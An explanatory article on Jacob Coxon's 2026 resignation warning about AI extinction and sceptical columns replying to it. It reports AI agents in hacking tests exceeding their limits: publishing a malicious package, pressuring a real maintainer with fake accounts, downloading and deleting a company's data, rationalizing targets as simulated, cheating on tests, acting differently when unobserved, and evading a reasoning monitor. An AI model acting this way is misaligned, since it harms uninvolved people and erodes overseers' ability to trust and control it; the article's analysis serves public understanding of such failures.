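# Skeptical and satirical columns answering Jacob Coxon's AI extinction warning

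## What did Jacob Coxon warn of?

Jacob Coxon is a British artificial intelligence researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. He announced his resignation in seven posts on the social network X, where he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The first post drew 169 million views in five days. Lawmakers, other AI researchers and newspaper columnists replied. The sceptical replies included two columns, Nolan Higdon's "The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart — It's That It's Stupid", which Truthdig published and Random Lengths News carried, and "El fin del mundo… otra vez" ("The end of the world… again"), in the Colombian daily El Espectador. Coxon had made several separate claims, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

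### The researcher and the thread

Coxon was 27 when he resigned. By his own account, he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first big stage in making a language model. Developers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and gradually adjust the network to better predict each next fragment. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, and later training turns it into an assistant with a manner and a set of rules. Coxon's job was to make models more powerful, while other people worked on keeping them under control.

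Accounts differ on how long Coxon did that job at Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he did it for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). He still holds equity in OpenAI. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a Daily Caller report that he moved from OpenAI in July 2026, which leaves ten weeks at most. The political scientist Ian Bremmer gave an even shorter time. In a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), he was surprised at so definitive a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". By any of these accounts, Coxon spent nearly all of the three years at OpenAI, and NDTV was wrong to report a three-year stint at Anthropic. Some of the press may also have inflated the earlier part of his career. According to Ara's *An Anthropic engineer resigns due to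 fear of AI* (2026), various outlets named him as a developer of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That was about three and a half years before he resigned, which is hard to reconcile with the three years he gave.

Coxon's short stay makes him a weaker witness to how Anthropic behaves over time. It matters less for what he wrote about opinion inside the laboratories, because colleagues who still worked there confirmed much of it within a day.

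Accounts date the thread differently because of time zones. The copies embedded in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) are stamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday the 8th in the United States. Some accounts also call the thread a letter. No separate open letter by Coxon from October has come to light, and on 1 October *What I learned from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic* (Rosenberg, 2026) still discussed the September resignation. The open letter of July 2026 is a different document, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

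Coxon was not the first to leave a laboratory with such a warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the thread with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's thread drew 169 million, according to paddo, who attributes the difference to serving staff agreeing publicly in the replies, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. By September, polls showed large majorities against building data centres rapidly, and politicians were ready to listen. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The Wall Street Journal also helped by publishing an exclusive quoting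 Coxon 18 minutes before the thread went up.

None of this is evidence that Coxon was right or wrong. Lichtenberg makes this point using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more and more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

### The terms of the argument

Coxon wrote for people who already knew the vocabulary. *Capability* means what an AI system can do, such as writing a program or finding a flaw in a bank's software. *Alignment* means how far the system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers can make a system very capable without making sure which goals it will pursue. Fear of extinction is mostly fear that this will happen with extremely capable systems.

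An *agent* is an AI system that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) gives the examples of Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, programs that took over software tasks lasting hours. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses people "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Nobody had built superintelligence when Coxon resigned, and his warning is about what happens if somebody does.

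The warning depends mostly on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* describes it as a hypothetical future system that improves its own capabilities automatically, but the loop can start while humans are still involved, once models write much of the code for their successors and run many of the experiments. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether each generation speeds up the research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. If it does, capability could pass in months through a range that alignment researchers had expected to take years.

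### Five claims in seven posts

The thread contains at least five claims, which its critics have tended to run together:

1. The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
2. They mean it, and are not saying so to sell a product.
3. The companies are racing toward self-improving superintelligence.
4. They do not know how to control it.
5. They are acting irresponsibly.

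Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This claim made the headlines, but it is narrower than they suggested. He was reporting the builders' belief that this could happen, and he gave no probability. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that the builders don't believe this, not that they are mistaken. In the same post, Coxon went further and said in his own voice that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". His reason was that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and to "acquire real power and resources". He did not explain in the thread why a system with such powers would use them to kill anyone.

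Coxon also qualified his report about what AI builders believe in his next post, though few of those who replied noticed. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". If so, "the people building AI" cannot mean all of them. The fair reading is that the belief is common among researchers, stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and far from universal.

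Coxon said bluntly, "This is not a marketing stunt." His evidence was that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and then "express fear privately". If they were running a sales campaign, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private. But this is testimony about private conversations, and Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* rightly notes that outsiders cannot verify it.

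Coxon wrote that Anthropic's people understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly. This is one former employee's interpretation of the company's reasoning, though a familiar one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the result a trap in which no company believes it can stop alone, since stopping would give the lead to whichever rival worries least.

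Coxon was least explicit about control. He came closest when he accused the laboratories of trying to "speedrun alignment" (rush through it, as players race through a video game) and asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Both phrases imply that the companies lack a method, but Coxon did not say so outright. A colleague who had not resigned stated it plainly.

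Coxon's charge of irresponsibility was about entering the race at all, not about misconduct. He called that "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging program) and said that justifying it would take "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that would change: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

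Coxon places the burden of proof on Anthropic, whose defence is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so the careful had better do it first. He answers that this defence works only if every alternative is worse, and that nobody has earned the right to be so sure of that. One alternative he had in mind was a pacing agreement between American laboratories. In July 2026 agents from OpenAI had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Coxon thought such warning shots had made these agreements more viable, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The charge of irresponsibility therefore depends on whether coordination is possible, and someone who thinks it hopeless can accept everything else Coxon wrote and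 still side with Anthropic.

All five claims concern systems that did not yet exist. Coxon told CNN the next evening that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent scared him, but that present models did not. Listing the blunders of today's chatbots therefore does not answer him directly, though it may bear on how soon the future systems will come.

### What other insiders said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread went up. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up that NDTV quoted, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried instead about superintelligence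 arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had thought.

Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. The end of the decade, Coxon's date, was a little over three years away in September 2026, or a little over four if 2030 counts as the decade's last year. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over those ten years would come to between 3% and 4% by the end of 2029. Hubinger gave no such breakdown, and the risk he described would hardly be spread evenly, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives. But his figure supports the claim that insiders take extinction seriously and does little to support Coxon's date. It is also a personal estimate, not an experimental result, and Anthropic did not adopt it.

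The press confused Coxon with Hubinger almost immediately. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's ten-year timeline to Coxon and wrongly called him a safety researcher. In Mexico, *Tres investigadores de Anthropic renuncian* (Gutierrez, 2026) reported that three researchers had resigned, when two of them had only spoken up.

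Those who spoke up backed some of Coxon's claims much more firmly than others. They strongly supported his account of what AI developers believe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction", Fortune (2026) reported. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there and elsewhere thought they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic addressed the question of sincerity, writing that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, saw no "viable scientific plan" for controlling the risks of AI that improves itself, which matches what Hubinger had said.

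There was less support for the charge of irresponsibility. Two OpenAI safety staff said, in a personal capacity, that the laboratories should slow down, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". These statements stop short of saying that their employers were gambling with people's lives. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not give a probability for literal extinction, though he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find the narrow path between the bad outcomes.

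These people chose to speak, and Zeteo could list only nine of them, including Coxon, from an industry that employs thousands. Their statements show that the fear is real and reaches senior staff, but not how many people share it. The July letter had far more signatures, but its signatories asked for the means to slow down, which a person might want without fearing extinction.

In its official response, a statement to CBS, Anthropic referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warmer, telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published the day before, Amodei had supported pacing AI development and shared Coxon's concern about recursive self-improvement, "including at Anthropic". But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and paddo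 pointed out that this is close to the opposite of the temporary ban Coxon had suggested.

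## What does "The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart — It's That It's Stupid" argue?

Higdon (2026), in *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart — It’s That It’s Stupid*, argues that AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough. According to the summary published with the column, recent reports of AI systems "breaking loose" show only that AI is "not intelligent enough to follow basic instructions" and are not a sign of superintelligence. This paragraph is based only on the headline and summary, so it omits Higdon's examples and any remedy. Editors often write headlines and summaries, so the wording may not be Higdon's.

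### The author and the two outlets

Nolan Higdon is an American media scholar who has taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and wrote *The Anatomy of Fake News* (2020). Truthdig, an American news and opinion site, published the column on 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon's thread, and last changed the page about two hours later. Random Lengths News, a newspaper in San Pedro, the port district of Los Angeles, also printed the column, but it is uncertain when it did so or whether it altered the text.

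Higdon's column accepts that AI is dangerous but disputes the reason. This sets it apart from two other pieces in Truthdig, which describes its reporting as coming "from a progressive perspective". In March 2024 Truthdig ran a piece by Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, on the people building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work). According to the blurb, those people were saying very scary things that readers would be wise to heed. *Discipline and Punish* (2026), which Truthdig took from the website Africa Is a Country and ran a week after Higdon's column, treats the apocalyptic threat as hype that misdirects opposition and regulation.

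### From disobedience to stupidity

Higdon argues that the AI systems that reportedly broke loose lack even the modest intelligence needed to follow basic instructions, since they did things their instructions ruled out. On this view, the reports show the opposite of the superintelligence some people see in them.

The inference also assumes that a system that fails to follow an instruction was unable to follow it. Suppose an office manager tells a cleaner to stay out of a locked room and later finds the cleaner inside. The cleaner may have misunderstood which room was meant, or may have understood, wanted something in the room and picked the lock. The instruction was basic in both cases, but only the misunderstanding is a failure of intelligence, and picking a lock takes some skill. Higdon treats AI systems' failures to follow instructions as a lack of capability, but they might instead reflect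 a lack of alignment. Which it was in any given incident depends on what the system did and what its operators had told it.

Higdon is surely right that a break-out doesn't show superintelligence, since a system far less capable than the best human experts can escape a badly built test environment. But that doesn't make the system stupid. Most of the levels of ability that matter lie between stupidity and superintelligence, and a moderately capable system that ignores its instructions could do a good deal of harm.

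Doctorow (2026) had made a similar objection to the break-out stories three days earlier in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, writing "No, it didn't 'go rogue.'" Doctorow attributed the alarm to AI insiders having frightened themselves. Higdon's explanation is about the machines rather than the people, so evidence from the incidents can count for or against it.

### How much of Coxon's warning it disputes

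Neither the headline nor the summary names Coxon or Anthropic. The column's stated target is the reports of AI breaking loose, which were only part of what was frightening people that week. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) described being asked about extinction by people who don't usually talk much about AI, and traced the anxiety to Coxon's resignation. Higdon's thesis answers this wider alarm more directly than it answers the thread, because it concerns what existing systems have already done, while Coxon's warning was about future ones.

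The column doesn't challenge Coxon's first two claims, about what AI developers believe and whether they mean it. If Higdon is right, the developers may be misreading their own evidence, but they could still be sincere.

Higdon and Coxon disagree only about superintelligence, and only partly. Higdon disputes that the break-outs are a sign that companies are getting near it, but a company can race toward something it is nowhere near reaching. Coxon had used one of the break-outs differently, as a warning shot that might persuade American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. For that purpose, it only has to show that developers can lose control of a system, and a stupid system would show that as well.

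Higdon and Coxon may then be closer on control than the headline suggests, because if AI can't follow basic instructions, its developers don't reliably control it. Higdon's thesis is also compatible with the charge of irresponsibility, though on other grounds, because a company that gives an unreliable system access to other people's computers is behaving badly whether or not anything smarter comes later. However, the headline and summary contain no accusation and no estimate of how large the danger is. Merchant flatly denied that AI would exterminate humanity, whereas Higdon's headline is about where the danger comes from, and a reader could accept it and still be unsure about extinction.

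The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If systems disobey because they are not intelligent enough, a more intelligent model should obey better, and the race that Coxon wanted to slow would help fix the problem. But a more intelligent model will be better at getting what it wants if systems disobey because they are pursuing something else. A critic who blames stupidity could avoid the first conclusion by arguing that no amount of further training will produce a system that understands what it is told. That would be a much stronger claim than the one in Higdon's summary, and it would count directly against Coxon's forecast. Break-outs by present systems could not establish it on their own, though, because it concerns what later systems will be unable to do.

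## Did the AI break-outs of 2026 show stupidity?

The systems that broke loose may have lacked capability, or they may have been misaligned and pursuing something else, and the two can look the same from outside. Similarly, a waiter who brings a bill that is too high may be bad at arithmetic or may be cheating. A month of bills will probably show which, because someone who can't add makes mistakes in both directions, while a cheat's mistakes favour the restaurant. Higdon attributed the break-outs to a lack of capability. Testing that means checking which way the systems' mistakes ran and how capable the systems were otherwise.

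The standard reason for treating a system's ability and its aims separately is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is much less than wisdom. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't show that the break-outs were failures of alignment. But if the thesis is right, a very capable system could still behave badly, so bad conduct alone doesn't prove that a system is stupid.

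### The incidents

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026 were taking a hacking test. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, called this "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blamed OpenAI for adding dangerous features to ordinary agents, removing restrictions and running many of them with poor containment. Both faulted the operators. Those failures explain how the agents could reach a real company, but not why they attacked it.

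OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the end of July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed, which it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag) from a practice network. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did.

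According to Anthropic, the models then acted in very different ways. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

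In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to "operational failures" because Claude seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. This is close to Higdon's reading, since it treats the attacks as a misunderstanding. Anthropic withdrew that assessment in September, after rereading the transcripts and rerunning parts of them, and instead blamed two forms of misalignment. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. The revised assessment was out by 9 September, six days before Higdon's column.

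The remaining case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the cyber safeguards. In the worst run, in late July, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm followed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across two challenges, including some that did not target real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the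 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

### Was there an instruction to break?

Higdon faults AI for failing to follow basic instructions, but in several of these cases the models had hardly any relevant instructions. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named the systems that were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. The one basic instruction was to find the flag, and the models took it much too far.

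AISI's testers had listed what was out of bounds, but the list did not include a stranger's software project. They had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Cyber Daily quotes AISI as explaining that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. The institute had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and it thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The limit Mythos 5 broke was mostly unstated, but a human tester would have taken it for granted.

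In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the incident with altered information to test whether stating the limit would have helped. A model on a very long task can't keep everything it has done in view, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 resumed from the edited summary, while another program, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to whatever it tried. Separately, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

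With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. It still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, so telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate.

Information that somebody would be hurt had made no difference to Mythos 5's behaviour, but when the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in only 3 runs out of 25. Three is still too many, and the same words might have worked better in the original prompt, since people don't normally put orders in a summary. Still, a system too stupid to follow a basic instruction would not have stopped in the other 22 runs once it was given one.

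### The case for stupidity

Some of the models' reasoning was foolish. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of notes for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it treated the date as proof that the environment was artificial because the clocks read 2026, which was the correct year. It also argued in circles, reasoning that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. In a few answers it counted its own posts to the project as evidence that somebody had staged the whole situation.

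The models in Anthropic's incidents made similar blunders. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a replica of the entire internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was targeting a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the company.

The Opus 4.7 case best supports Higdon's argument. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of its run with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An agent that had misunderstood its job would behave the same way after learning of its mistake, although Opus 4.7 almost never checked.

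The models often seem not to have considered the consequences at all. In the AISI replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These figures come from the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, which may omit some of what influences them. With that reservation, we would ordinarily call someone thoughtless for attacking a stranger's computer without considering whether it might do harm, and "stupid" would be close to accurate.

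### Mistakes that ran one way

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the attack could continue. If the models were simply bad at weighing evidence, some of their bad arguments should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

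The comparison is imperfect, because the maintainer was in fact real, and a model arguing for the truth has sound evidence available and less need of bad arguments. Two other findings don't have this weakness. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models, so low general capability can't be the explanation. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from its PyPI run, without the surrounding context. These copies were as intelligent as the one that had been trying to finish the task, but they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

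Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. When Anthropic tried to read the model's internal activity, it found weak signs that the model was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed. Clearer evidence made little difference to the PyPI attack, but Mythos 5 stopped when researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. AISI's 16 clarifications were less effective, and nobody has explained the difference.

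It is also unclear where the bias comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, whether or not those conclusions are true, but they admit that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic inspected its own training and found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on. This is some evidence against the idea that training directly rewards the bias.

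Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. "Pursuing something else" here therefore means pursuing the task itself in ways that harmed other people. Doctorow's objection that the AI "didn't 'go rogue'" is fair if going rogue means rebelling.

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, makes a philosophical argument for the stupidity reading in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), written with Nobel Suhendra. He argues that a general intelligence questions its plan when the world shows the plan to be absurd. A chess engine never has to do this, because its goal is fixed and every situation it will meet is a legal position. Archer calls language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and can't notice that it has stopped making sense. He concludes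 that the break-outs mark "the boundaries of AI's generality", and that an all-powerful general intelligence that mindlessly carries out a ruinous command is a contradiction in terms.

Much of this disagreement with Bostrom is over the meaning of "intelligence". Bostrom means skill at reaching goals, while Archer includes the good sense to doubt them, so a system could be brilliant by Bostrom's measure and not generally intelligent by Archer's. It could still be dangerous, and Archer agrees that these systems pose risks. Archer also makes the empirical claim that language models cannot step back from what they are doing, which the incidents don't fully support. When asked, Mythos 5 could usually identify what was wrong with its plan, which suggests that it had the understanding but didn't use it. Anthropic's internal research model stopped without being asked. That may have been luck, since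 it continued the attack in most of the replays, but it shows that stopping unprompted is possible.

### How capable were they?

In *The Secret's Out*, the conservative commentator Ann Coulter (2026) gave the popular version of the argument under the label "artificial stupidity". She wrote that her robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the couch and that Google's chatbot can't be trusted even with punctuation. When she asked it to correct the punctuation of her political columns without changing the language, she said, it cut remarks linking ethnic minorities to crime without telling her. It refused to work on another column until she replaced the words for racial and religious groups with harmless ones.

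So the program could punctuate, but it applied some rule about offensive content instead of following her instruction. Her wishes conflicted with, presumably, Google's. Her complaint is therefore about alignment, though she calls the problem stupidity. The vacuum cleaner is a better example of low capability, but we can learn little from it about a language model that can work on a hacking problem for a day.

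The break-ins took skill. Runs in Anthropic's incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 got past a series of obstacles before its package was online. A less capable system would have given up or got stuck, as AISI's researchers saw in a larger experiment with 100 simulated hacking challenges that specified the permitted target. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons it gave when it held back.

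| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
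| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Among the OpenAI models, the attack rate rose with capability, from 0% to 7% to 32%, and it also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If stupidity were the cause, we would expect the weaker models to attack more often. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but seemingly for the wrong reason. It mostly held back because the attack looked impractical, so its limitations were protecting people.

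Anthropic's later models hardly attacked at all, as Higdon's diagnosis would predict if more intelligence brings more obedience. But those models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or only better at spotting a test. Some of the other figures are uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher.

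Evidence about raw ability has accumulated since Higdon wrote. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network was hardened, with no deliberately planted way in, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. However, the test favoured the attackers, because there were no active defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

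Higdon could not have known any of this in mid-September, nor could he have known of the AISI replays, which appeared in late October. But AISI had already reported in the spring that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. In July it had found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, and a model that cheats usually understands the rules well enough to see what it would gain by breaking them.

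### Newport's case against superintelligence

Newport's argument is stronger than Higdon's because, like Coxon's warning, it is about future systems. Writing two days after Coxon resigned, he argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible, and that if it is, the laboratories are "many, many key technical innovations away". He said that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies' answer is that the models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport called this a warmed-over trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, and said it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

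Newport's earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traced the worry to communities that reason from expected value, in which an unlikely disaster deserves a lot of attention if it would be bad enough. Bostrom was among those who worked through what a sufficiently smart AI might do. That history explains why people were thinking about superintelligence before anyone had a machine to worry about, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

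Much the same is true of calling self-improvement a trope. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, but there was nothing to test the idea on. Researchers can now test it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check part of the reasoning.

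Doubling the pace falls far short of an explosion. AI also does best on well-specified tasks, and the estimate doesn't show whether the acceleration will last. Newport could accept the figure and still hold that the models are getting faster at refining a method that will never produce superintelligence. But he can no longer dismiss the loop as a rhetorical device, because part of it is already running. The AI proof of a famous conjecture also counts against him, though less directly. Finding it didn't require superintelligence, but it makes it harder to be confident about the method's limits.

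The other reply is that AI can do a great deal of harm without being superintelligent. Newport agrees, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He compares OpenAI's conduct to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He blames the pursuit of superintelligence for this recklessness and wants outside intervention, so he is closer to Coxon's charge of irresponsibility than a reader would guess from his title. Neither side has proof on the main point. Newport asserts that crucial innovations are missing but does not name them, and the laboratories have not shown that they can do without them.

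### Stupidity as poor judgement

Higdon's thesis is much stronger if "stupid" means lacking judgement, as when people call a clever colleague stupid for driving home drunk. The investigators describe this kind of failing when they write of recklessness and of models that ignored strong evidence. Mythos 5 was a capable system that rationalized actions it could often recognize as wrong when asked.

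The evidence doesn't support the implied contrast between a stupid AI, which is the real danger, and a smart one, which isn't. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and behaved worse, so judgement doesn't automatically improve with capability, and the problem may not go away as models advance. Later models may have improved. In Anthropic's recreation of a capture-the-flag incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic credits changes in its training, including its alignment training, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning. That is some evidence that developers have to teach judgement separately, and a company racing to make its models more capable may not take the time.

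Poor judgement is also not always easy to spot from outside. When Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen did well. But a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 wrote such a persuasive case that nothing around it was real.

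## Is the extinction warning marketing or a distraction?

Coxon said "This is not a marketing stunt" before anyone had accused him of one. Several writers made the accusation anyway that autumn, usually with other objections: that extinction talk draws attention away from the harm AI already does, that Coxon had not worked at Anthropic long enough to know much about it, and that he offered no remedy. Neither of the two main columns leads with any of these objections. Higdon blames the machines, and the title of the El Espectador column makes fun of how often people announce the end of the world.

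These objections concern the people giving the warning or its effect on the public. Even if all of them were right, AI might still kill everyone. But they could be good reasons to trust the warning less, or to wish Coxon had put it differently.

### Who profits from fear?

The journalist Kat Tenbarge made the marketing accusation most plainly in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), published in the newsletter Spitfire News. Tenbarge called apocalyptic statements "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation, and wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Warning that a product may kill people is an unusual way to promote it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the accusation, explains the reasoning behind it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). If an AI is clever enough to wipe out humanity, it must also be clever enough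 to do office work.

Other writers also looked for a motive. Science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Palacio's *El fascismo del fin de los tiempos (Sobrepensadores)* (2026), published in December in El Espectador's cultural magazine, discusses what lies behind the AI companies' warnings. Its title, "The fascism of the end times", suggests a political explanation.

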